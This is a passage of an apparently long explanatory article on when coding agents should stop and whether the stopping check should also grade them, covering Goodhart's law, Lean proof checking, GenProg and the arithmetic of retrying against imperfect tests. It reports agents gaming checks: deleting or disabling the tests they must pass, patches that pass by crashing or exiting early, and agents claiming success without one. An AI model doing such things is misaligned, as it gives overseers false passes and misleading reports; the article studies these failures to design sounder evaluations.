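| A separate model with tools | Claude Code, agent-based Stop hook (experimental) | Files and command output | Yes |
| The working agent | Codex Goals | The conversation and anything it decides to check | Yes |

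Suppose the login agent passes all four tests, then breaks the null-password case while tidying the file and announces that it has finished. A script would rerun the tests and catch the mistake. The model behind `/goal` would have the earlier pass in the conversation and would need to detect that an edit came after it. A Codex agent could rerun the tests, but only if its audit led it to. A script is therefore the safest of the three when a program can check the criterion, although it misses anything the tests don't cover. A model is more useful when the condition is hard to express in code, such as "every item in the design document has an implementation". Neither company's documentation reports how often the model's verdicts are wrong.

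### Writing the condition

Both companies recommend that a condition name a measurable end state, the evidence that will prove it, and anything that must not change along the way. In OpenAI's example, the end state is a response time below 120 milliseconds, the checkout benchmark provides the evidence, and the correctness tests have to keep passing. If the benchmark can't run, the agent has to report this as a blocker instead of declaring success.

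OpenAI adds three more parts: which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report that it is blocked. For the login task, a condition with all six parts could read:

> The test command's output shows that all four login tests pass, and no test file has changed. Edit only the login module. After each failed attempt, note the test results before trying something else. If the tests cannot run, stop and report what is missing.

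Without the ban on changing test files, the agent could meet the condition by deleting a test. Both companies advise against vague goals such as "improve performance", which leave nothing to verify. For work that can't be tested this way, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service can repeatedly check and revise the output against a written rubric.

### What agents do after their tests pass

Even a clear condition doesn't settle whether the agent should stop the first time its work passes. Yang and colleagues investigated this with about 6,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran eight models whose weights anyone can download in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, and also ran their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in a more elaborate harness, SWE-agent. They recovered the patch after each command and scored these patches on held-out tests, though for four of the models they scored only some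 of them.

A rule that only ends a run can't affect anything the agent did earlier. The researchers could therefore take a finished run, find the command at which a rule would have stopped it, and look up whether the patch was correct at that point. Because the outcomes with and without the rule come from the same run, most of the random variation between runs cancels out. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points this way takes 56 tasks, compared with about 1,200 for separate runs, which is more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

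In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B's tests passed in 60% of its runs. The model then issued another 18 commands, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and clean up. These commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs, but in at least 80% of those runs the model submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, the work after the first pass made up 66% of the cost, but more of it was useful. Over 386 runs, this work fixed 24 failing patches and broke 3 passing ones.

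Closed models also keep working after they have solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how many steps agents take after first producing a patch that passes the benchmark's official tests. In successful runs, a median of 54% of the steps came after that point for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the setting, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and failed. The agent never sees the official tests, so no real stopping rule could use that point, and some of the extra work is reasonable checking.

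Yang and colleagues' data also support this caution. In about 30% of the runs where the agent's tests passed, the patch failed the held-out tests. The agent was usually running the project's existing tests, which may not cover the bug. Choosing more relevant tests helped only somewhat. When the agent ran the file or module that contains the held-out tests, 72% of its patches passed them, compared with 60% when it ran other project tests.

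Stopping an agent when a test passes on a faulty patch does harm only if the agent would later have fixed the patch. In mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs with a passing test had passed on a faulty patch, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one, so stopping at the first pass would have lost a correct patch only in that smaller group.

### Waiting for a second pass

Stopping mini-SWE-agent the first time the agent's tests passed saved 24–31% of the cost but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a stricter rule: stop once the agent's tests have passed twice with no change to the patch in between. The second pass may come from different tests, and the unchanged patch shows that the agent found no reason to edit after the first.

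In a test on 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B, with criteria written down in advance, the stopping rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point. Quality would count as preserved if the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded any loss greater than 2 points. It didn't, so the rule may be nearly harmless, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The new runs also reused tasks from earlier tests, so they show more about how the rule behaves on repeated attempts than on unfamiliar work.

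An earlier analysis of the same runs had met the criterion, with no measured loss. The researchers then found that their scoring left out edits the agent had already staged, or marked for inclusion in the next commit, so some finished patches had looked empty. Correcting this error, which had made the stopping rule look better than it was, raised the score for running to the end and revealed the 1-point loss.

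The rule's effect differed widely between agents, and a simple identity explains why:

change in success = −r · u · δ

Here r is the share of runs in which the rule fires, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards. The net repair per change, δ, is the number of patches that later work fixes minus the number it breaks, divided by the number of runs with a later change. A run contributes nothing if the rule never fires or if the patch would have stayed the same.

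In an example with 100 runs, the rule fires in 80, so r = 0.8. In 20 of those 80 runs the agent would have gone on to change its patch, so u = 0.25. Of the 20 changes, 3 would have fixed a faulty patch, 1 would have broken a correct one and 16 would not have changed the verdict, so δ = (3 − 1)/20 = 0.1. The change in success is −0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.02, a loss of 2 percentage points. This matches the direct count, since stopping loses three fixes and prevents one breakage, a net loss of 2 successes in 100 runs.

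For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the two-pass rule fired in 88% of runs. If the agent had continued, 40% of those patches would have changed, with an average net gain in success (δ) of 0.08 per changed patch. Stopping early therefore lowered the success rate by 2.8 points over all runs, with a saving of 54.2%. In mini-SWE-agent, δ was almost the same at 0.07, but only 10% of the patches would have changed, and the loss over all runs was 0.3 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they fixed, so δ was negative and stopping early raised the success rate by 0.9 points.

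A developer can measure r and u from ordinary runs, but measuring δ requires held-out tests. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the loss for a new agent using δ from the other agents, but the predictions weren't significantly better than simpler ones and failed for DeepSeek, whose δ had the opposite sign.

The best number of passes to wait for also depends on λ, the value of a solved task. In SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass was best when a solution was worth up to 300,000 tokens, and waiting for the fourth or fifth pass was best when it was worth 10 million.

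### Asking the agent, or training it

Simply asking the agent whether it has finished may not work. At the first passing test, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether it would submit now. They put the question 439 times, and the model said yes just 6–7% of the time. Usually it gave no answer and carried on working. Yet in 61–72% of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the held-out tests. Telling the agent in the prompt to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced the cost by only 8.4%.

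A second copy of the model, which saw only the issue, the patch and the test output, was also too cautious. It asked for more work on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct. On the same runs, stopping at its first approval saved 14.0%, while the two-pass rule saved 20.8% with the same loss of success. This judge resembles the one behind `/goal`, but it had to decide whether a patch was ready to submit, which is a vaguer question than whether a stated condition holds. The result therefore doesn't measure how well `/goal` works, but it is a reason to give a judge a precise condition.

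Training the agent to stop was more effective. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cutting each one where the two-pass rule would have stopped it and adding a submission there. The training set had 215 of these examples and 896 in which the agent carried on as before. The trained agent stopped without any rule in the harness. Over six repetitions of the training, it saved an average of 30.0% of the cost on 256 other tasks and lost an average of 1.2 points of success, with changes in success ranging from −3.1 to +1.2 points across repetitions. This again did not establish the 2-point margin.

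Fine-tuning on the same runs without the stopping examples saved nothing. The position of the examples was also crucial, because when the researchers placed them at random earlier commands, the agent gave up so readily that it solved only 2.2% of tasks.

This evidence all comes from eight open models, four of them from the Qwen family, with extended reasoning switched off where possible. The tasks come only from repositories that the researchers could run locally and where the reference repair passed. The rules also work only if the agent runs the project's tests. Runs with Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash rarely included a recognizable test pass, so the rules almost never fired. Counting the agent's own scripts as tests made the rules fire more often for Gemma-4-26B, but Qwen3.6-27B then lost 8.7 points when stopped at the first pass and 5.7 when stopped at the second.

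Stopping when tests pass removes only part of the waste. Yang and colleagues calculated how much a stopping rule based on complete held-out results could save without losing any successes. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the rule would save 25% of the cost if it could stop runs only at passing tests, and 75% if it could stop them anywhere. Nearly half of that 75% would come from abandoning at the start the 30% of runs that never produce a correct patch. Passing tests can't identify those runs, so this saving depends on recognizing early that an attempt will fail.

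## One criterion for both stopping and grading

When stopping and grading share a criterion, the check that ends the run also grades the work, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate grading step. Alternatively, the evaluator can grade the run with something the agent never encountered, such as held-out tests.

The main advantage of using the same criterion for stopping and grading is that the agent's instructions always match how it is scored. Anthropic describes a mismatch in Terminal-Bench, where a task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests expect it at a specific path. An agent that saves a working script elsewhere fails. If it could run the same tests, it would see the missing-file error and move the script.

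The agent also gets feedback in time to act on it. In the login run, the failing null-password test led the agent to widen its condition. With only a hidden grader, it might have stopped after handling the empty string.

A single test suite is also easier to maintain. If the website's owner starts requiring passwords of at least 12 characters, someone may have to update the test that logs in with the right password. With separate suites for stopping and grading, they would have to make that edit twice, and the suites could give different results until they had done both.

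A stopping rule also has to exist before the run starts, so the team has to define success early. Anthropic recommends this for evaluations in general, because two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about edge cases until they write a test that resolves them. Teams that wait have to reverse-engineer their success criteria from a live system. A team could write a separate grader just as early, but could also put off writing it.

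### Four premises

These advantages justify using the stopping verdict as the grade only if four things are true:

1. The person who delegates the task and the person who evaluates the agent want the same thing.
2. The check captures what they want.
3. The check stays as accurate when an agent works to satisfy it.
4. The agent can't alter the verdict.

If all four hold, a separate grader would only repeat the result.

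The people in premise 1 often have different purposes. The website's owner wants a working login and is happy with a task that every agent passes, but someone comparing agents learns almost nothing from that task. Anthropic separates capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which test whether an agent still handles what it used to and should have a pass rate near 100%. The owner's tests suit a regression suite but may be too easy for a capability comparison. An evaluator may also care about something the owner didn't think to ask for, such as whether the agent opened customer records while doing the task.

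Tests cover only a sample of the required behaviour, which is a problem for Premise 2. Using the same check for stopping and grading makes the resulting false passes harder to find. If a faulty repair passes the stopping check, a separate grader may still catch it, but the same check will pass it again.

When the same check is used for stopping and grading, the agent can often correct a false fail with extra work. For example, if the check rejects a correct repair because of the wording of an error message, the agent can read the test output and change the wording. False passes stay in the results as successes, so the errors that remain mostly raise the score.

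### Goodhart's law

A check can be accurate on ordinary work and still fail premise 3. Suppose a company's programmers have fixed the login bug many times, and nearly every repair that passed the two original tests also let customers in. The tests were reliable for those repairs because no programmer would have submitted a function that refuses everyone, but an agent that keeps any edit that makes the tests pass might submit one.

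In *Knowing When to Stop: The Art of Making a Loop Converge*, an essay for the investment firm a16z, Yoko Li (2026) points out that the check both stops the loop and defines what counts as progress. The loop therefore converges on a result that passes the check, even if that isn't what the user intended.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with a bounty on rat tails in French-colonial Hanoi. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which bred more rats with tails to sell.

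David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them. All four could affect the login task.

Regressional Goodhart arises when the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, for instance because of noise. The login function's measured response time varies with the load on the server. If the agent times ten versions and submits the fastest, the winner probably owes part of its lead to a quiet moment. Say the measurement M is the true quality G plus an independent error N, and both are normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a version that measures m is then

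expected G = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

If the error varies as much as the quality does, only half of the measured lead is real. Choosing the option with the best measurement still helps on average, and anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the exaggeration. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to beat.

In extremal Goodhart, the search moves outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. The function that refuses every password is an example. This form is harder to anticipate because the correlation can break down abruptly, with no sign of it in the cases people have already seen.

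Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. On a working website, a security log entry accompanies a blocked login, but an agent can add code that writes the entry without blocking anything.

Adversarial Goodhart is the only one of the four mechanisms that requires someone to game the measure deliberately, as the rat catchers did. A login agent would do this if it recognized the test inputs and wrote code that handled only those.

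How much damage this does depends on how far the measure can differ from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. Login repairs can have large discrepancies, as with the function that accepts any password except an empty or null one.

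The law does not apply where the check and the requirement are identical. An agent that passes a complete check for sorting has sorted the list, however hard it optimized for the check. In most coding tasks the check only partly matches the requirement, and experiments can measure the gap by comparing results on visible and held-out tests.

### Keeping the verdict out of the agent's reach

Premise 4 is doubtful because agents usually work in the environment where the tests are stored. The login agent could delete the null-password test or change its expected result. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' experiments with faulty environments, some agents disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

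The evaluator can prevent the simplest kinds of tampering by running a clean copy of the tests that the agent can't edit. But the tests still have to run the agent's code, which may be able to interfere with the program that reports the result, so a secure grader needs protection from that code as well as from the agent.

### Degrees of sharing

An evaluator can share some parts of the criterion and keep others separate.

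| What the agent and the grader share | How it works on the login task | What the grade can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | Both start from the rule that the function must refuse empty, null and wrong passwords and accept the right one. The evaluator's tests stay private. | Misreadings of the rule and gaps in the agent's own testing |
| The criteria, with different test cases | The agent has one visible test for each of the four requirements. The grader tests the same requirements with other accounts and passwords. | Repairs that work only on the visible cases |
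| The tests, returning only pass or fail | The agent submits a repair and learns whether all four tests passed, but not which one failed. The evaluator reruns them on the final code. | Damage after the last pass, unstable tests and some tampering |
| The verdict | The pass that ends the run is also the grade. | Nothing further about correctness |

Different test cases can expose a false pass that even the four-test grader would miss. Suppose the visible test for the right password logs in as one customer, whose password is "violet-harbour-62". A function that accepts only that string, whichever customer is logging in, passes all four tests but fails when the grader tries a second customer with a different password.

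Returning only pass or fail makes it harder for an agent to fit its code to particular inputs, but it also removes much useful feedback. An agent that had fixed only the empty-string case would learn that something was still wrong but not what. It could also keep submitting guesses, and each attempt is another chance of a false pass.

Most of the benefits of using one criterion don't require stopping and grading to share a verdict. A common specification ensures that the score measures what the agent was instructed to do, provided the grader tests nothing outside it, and visible tests give the agent feedback. Sharing the verdict mainly saves the work of writing and maintaining a second set of tests.

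### What a shared verdict leaves to measure

If the harness ends a run when the check passes and records the same pass as the grade, every run that stops on success necessarily scores 100%, whatever the quality of the work. If s out of n runs stop this way, the score over all runs is s/n. This is the completion rate, or how often the agent obtained a pass before something else ended the run.

The following invented results for 100 runs each show what an evaluator could still learn.

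| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stopped on a pass | 80 | 80 |
| Score among those runs | 100% | 100% |
| Average cost per run | $0.40 | $1.10 |
| Runs without a pass in which the agent reported that it hadn't finished | 18 | 6 |
| Runs without a pass in which the agent claimed success | 2 | 14 |
| Correct repairs, according to a separate grader | 78 | 61 |

Both agents have the same completion rate. Comparing completion rates is fair only under equal limits, because an agent with twice as many turns has more chances to pass. Agent A costs less and does better on honest non-completion, which the evaluator measures by comparing the agent's closing message with the harness's record of how the run ended.

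The last row shows the largest difference in quality, which can't be measured when the same verdict is used for both stopping and grading. Yang and colleagues needed held-out tests to find that about 30% of patches failed after the agent's own tests had passed. If they had graded with the agent's tests, those patches would have counted as solved.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics comes closest to having a check that can safely serve as both stopping condition and grader. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the permitted axioms. An agent can run Lean after each attempt and stop when it accepts the proof, and anyone else can repeat the check. Unless the kernel has a bug, an agent can't find an accepted proof of a false statement however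 long it searches, so premise 3 holds for the formal statement.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The result concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with one number from each row and column in every product. Computers can find determinants quickly, even using only addition and multiplication. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably efficient method exists for the permanent. VP is the class of polynomials that circuits of additions and multiplications can compute efficiently, and VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent.

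Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) on the size of a circuit for an n × n permanent, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every fixed k, so no circuit of polynomial size is large enough. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A check that asked only for "more than any polynomial" would pass both proofs without distinguishing between them, even though Anthropic's bound is stronger.

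Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a stronger guarantee of correctness than journals normally demand. Anthropic's has roughly 73,000 lines, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. A person can trust that the proof passed Lean's check without reading every line, but someone still has to confirm that the final theorem matches what Valiant meant, including the definitions of the permanent and of a circuit's size.

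This reading can be the hard part. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No correct prover could pass a check that requires proving that statement. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

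A faulty statement can also produce a false pass. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. In a perfect difference set modulo v, every nonzero remainder modulo v occurs exactly once as a difference. For example, {0, 1, 3} is a perfect difference set modulo 7. Paul Erdős asked whether every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) shows that some can't, with a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote. An existing Lean translation of the problem had accidentally allowed v = 0.

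Arithmetic modulo 0 is ordinary arithmetic on the integers. If infinite sets are allowed, any finite Sidon set of integers can be extended by repeatedly adding to it two very large numbers whose difference does not yet occur between members of the set. The Lean statement would then be true although the real conjecture is false. An agent told to "stop when Lean accepts a proof" could have stopped with a valid proof and the wrong answer. The researchers avoided this by checking by hand that their own statement matched what they meant.

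The faulty translation came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection that now has 7,559 statements. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that don't match the intended mathematics. Automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the collection's statements, and when people inspect the results, they mainly find more misformalizations. An agent that searches thousands of statements for one it can prove will tend to find the faulty ones, because those can be much easier. This tendency makes a check less reliable, but it can also help people repair the check if someone examines the passes.

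*AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false goals that an AI agent failed to catch in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept trying to restructure its proofs until a human found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before the agent starts, and again if the agent keeps failing.

Whether a pass is false also depends on what the user wants to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean an incorrect proof of a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on that pass, but a referee grading the written proof can't. Xena found a related mismatch in the mathematics papers that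 OpenAI released in October 2026. For around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Premise 4 needs attention even for Lean proofs. Lean's `sorry` keyword lets an unfinished proof compile, and an author can add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. A grader has to reject both. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof's five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels also accepted the proof, and one verified that the theorems match a published statement of the problem. Independent kernels matter because Lean's own kernel has had at least one soundness bug.

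### GenProg's test suite

Automated program repair is an example in which all the protections are weaker. GenProg, which predates coding agents based on language models, made random changes to a faulty program and favoured the versions that passed more tests. It accepted a patch when the test suite reported a full pass, and its developers counted each accepted patch as a repair. By that count, GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software.

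In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests, compared the outputs with the correct ones and then examined the surviving patches.

| | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch | Share of the 105 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg accepted the patch | 414 | 55 | 52% |
| The patched program gave correct outputs on every test input | 110 | 18 | 17% |
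| The patch was correct | 5 | 2 | 2% |

Faulty test scripts caused the drop from 55 defects to 18. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally signals success. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches passed despite producing wrong output.

When GenProg repaired the programming language PHP, a patch could affect its own test result, because the developers' test script was written in PHP and GenProg ran it with the patched version. A patch could pass by making the script exit early with code 0. It could also pass by crashing the script, because the harness checked only the exit-code part of the status. GenProg reported repairs for 28 PHP defects, but when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only 5 of those defects had a patch that passed.

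The further drop from 18 defects to 2 happened because the tests covered too little. Of the 110 patches that gave correct outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Often only one test exercised the broken feature and no test required it to work, so deleting the feature was enough to pass. One libtiff patch removed a faulty safety check, which reopened a security hole through which an attacker could run code. GenProg's blind search broke premise 3 by keeping whatever passed, without any intent to cheat.

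Qi and colleagues argue that the same tests might have been adequate for human developers, who understand what a program is for and want to repair it. To see how easy the tests were to pass, they built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali passed the corrected tests on 27 defects and produced correct patches for 3, doing at least as well as GenProg on both counts.

They then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and reran GenProg on the defects where it had produced one. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. The stronger tests screened out incorrect patches but didn't help GenProg find correct ones. The changes available to a later system included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches.

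## What repeated attempts do to the meaning of a pass

GenProg kept changing programs until their tests passed, and most of its accepted patches were wrong. An agent that makes an honest attempt every time can have the same problem if it retries until an imperfect check passes. Three probabilities determine the size of the problem.

### The chance of ending with correct work

Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, τ (the Greek letter tau) the chance that the check passes a correct attempt, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. Assume for now that these stay the same from one attempt to the next and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt then has three possible results:

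- It is correct and passes, with probability a = τp.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability f(1 − p).
- It fails the check, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + f(1 − p) is the total chance of a pass.

The harness stops at the first pass, or after N attempts. To end with correct work on attempt k, the agent has to fail the check k − 1 times and then pass with a correct attempt, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Adding this up for every k from 1 to N gives

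chance of ending with correct work = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor in the large brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and a/s is the share of passes that are correct. More attempts raise the chance of a pass towards 1 but do not change a/s, so retrying cannot raise the chance of a correct result above a/s.

Suppose an agent repairs a bug correctly in 30% of attempts, and the check passes 95% of correct repairs and 10% of wrong ones. The chance that an attempt is both correct and passes is a = 0.285, and the chance that it passes at all is s = 0.355, so the ceiling on ending with a correct repair is a/s, or about 80%. If the agent stops at the first pass and has up to ten attempts, it gets a pass 98.8% of the time but ends with a correct repair only 79.3% of the time. If the same check also grades the run, the evaluator records about 99% success, and roughly one in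 five of those successes is wrong.

The table also includes a harder bug, which the agent repairs correctly in 2% of attempts. With the same check, the ceiling falls to about 16%.

| Attempts allowed | Passes (p = 0.3) | Correct (p = 0.3) | Passes (p = 0.02) | Correct (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 28.5% | 11.7% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 58.7% | 31.2% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 79.3% | 71.2% | 11.6% |
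| 50 | over 99.9% | 80.3% | 99.8% | 16.2% |

For any one bug, a pass on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as a pass on the first. The gap between the columns grows because retrying turns failed runs into passes, and a fixed share of those passes are false.

### Why hard tasks suffer most

When a task is harder, more of the attempts being checked are wrong. On the harder bug, 98 of every 100 attempts are wrong. About 10 of those wrong attempts pass the check, compared with about 2 correct ones.

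Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, puts this in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by τ/f, whatever the task:

odds after a pass = p/(1 − p) · τ/f

In the example, τ/f is 9.5. The easier bug starts at odds of 3 to 7, which a pass raises to about 4 to 1. The harder bug starts at 1 to 49 and only reaches about 1 to 5. To give the harder bug an 80% ceiling, the check would have to pass only about 0.5% of wrong repairs instead of 10%.

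False fails lower the ceiling only when the check also produces false passes. If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100% and a low τ only means more attempts. If f isn't zero, every correct attempt that the check rejects gives a wrong one another chance to pass. If τ fell from 0.95 to 0.5 in the example, the ceiling for the easier bug would drop from 80% to 68%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers found 28 defects in their own checks, of which 24 were false fails that denied agents credit and 2 were false passes.

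Recent measurements suggest that the example's check is better than many real ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues and ran them on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already classified as correct or incorrect. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared model-written programs with a model's direct judgment for checking the work of web agents. The ceilings below come from putting the average rates into the formula.

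| Check | τ | f | Ceiling (p = 0.3) | Ceiling (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 95% | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| Tests written by GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 11.4% | 65% | 8% |
| Tests written by Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 14.1% | 67% | 9% |
| Generated programs, web tasks | 77.8% | 3.5% | 91% | 31% |
| Model judgments, web tasks | 98.6% | 31.7% | 57% | 6% |

For the two sets of agent-written tests, f also includes runs that gave no clear verdict on a wrong patch, so the real ceilings may be a little higher. Lu and colleagues also removed the issues that were easiest to write tests for. The web comparison covers only 36 tasks. The generated programs reject more than a fifth of valid work but still have the highest ceiling in the table, because they pass so little invalid work.

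Human-written tests can leave a share of false passes similar to the one in five in the worked example. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. A model wrote the new tests, so some of the rejected patches may be correct.

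Errors also build up over a long task with a check after each step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that if the agent retries every step until it passes, and no later step corrects an earlier error, all n steps are correct with probability (a/s)^n. If the ceiling a/s is 80% for each step, all five steps of a five-step task are correct only about a third of the time, even though every check passed.

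### What the loop reports

A loop graded by its own check reports a success rate of 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes, where s is the chance that a single attempt passes. Pass@k uses the same formula, with k attempts and the chance that a single attempt is correct in place of s. In the worked example, pass@10 is 97.2%, while the loop reports 98.8%.

Neither figure is a good measure of a single attempt, which succeeds 30% of the time. The loop would deliver correct work at the pass@10 rate if the check were perfect, but with an imperfect check it reports success at roughly that rate and delivers correct work less often.

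On hard tasks, the reported success rate can exceed even pass@k. For the harder bug, pass@10 is 18.3%, but the loop reports success in 71.2% of runs, most of which never contained a correct repair.

### The first measurements of the ceiling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the limits of retrying until the tests pass, which researchers at the time hoped would let weak models match strong ones. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, as the check, and the much longer test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to decide which solutions were correct. They collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

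One problem requires a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also cut off their decimals, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often than those of stronger models. This limits what a weak model can gain from retrying. It can never catch up with a strong model whose first attempt is more likely to be correct than the weak model's passing solution. In the worked example, the retrying agent repairs the bug at most 80% of the time, so a model that repairs it on the first attempt 85% of the time would do better, even if the retries were free.

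The researchers then penalized false passes, since a bug that gets through the tests can do harm. A correct solution earned 1 point, a run without a pass earned nothing, and a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

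A small number of attempts is best even when attempts carry no penalty, because the task's difficulty is unknown and each failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard. If p were known, every attempt would have the same expected value, and the agent should either keep trying until it passed or never start.

In Stroebl and colleagues' theoretical model, this evidence builds up quickly. With values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The check passes every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one attempt fails the check, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%. On a hard task, the next attempt has a 13% chance of a correct pass and a 22% chance of a false one. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, a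 third attempt is expected to do more harm than good, so the best limit is two attempts.

The same process makes late passes less reliable across a set of tasks, even though it doesn't on any single task. If the set has equal numbers of the two bugs in the worked example, about 64% of first-attempt passes are correct, but only 26% of tenth-attempt passes are. The share falls because nearly all runs on the easier bug have already passed by the tenth attempt, so most of the remaining runs are on the harder one.

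*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) found a milder decline in agents that repair their own stored skills (reusable procedures). Skills that the system accepted without repair passed 91.0% of hidden tests. The rate fell to 89.7% after one round of repair, 87.9% after two and 85.4% after three. Only about seven of the 300 episodes needed three rounds, so the last figure is uncertain.

The 2024 experiments used short problems, tests written by people and models that are now far out of date. False passes rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, and the researchers couldn't explain why. These factors affect the numbers that go into the formula, but not the formula itself.

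Stroebl and colleagues could see the false passes only because they had a second, stricter set of tests. They point out that the gaps "would have been invisible" if HumanEval and MBPP had served as both verifiers and benchmarks. A criterion used both to stop an agent and to grade it has the same two roles.

### Generation and selection

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, explains that a system must both generate at least one correct candidate and select it. More attempts help with generation but may do little for selection. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems over repeated attempts, but its most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

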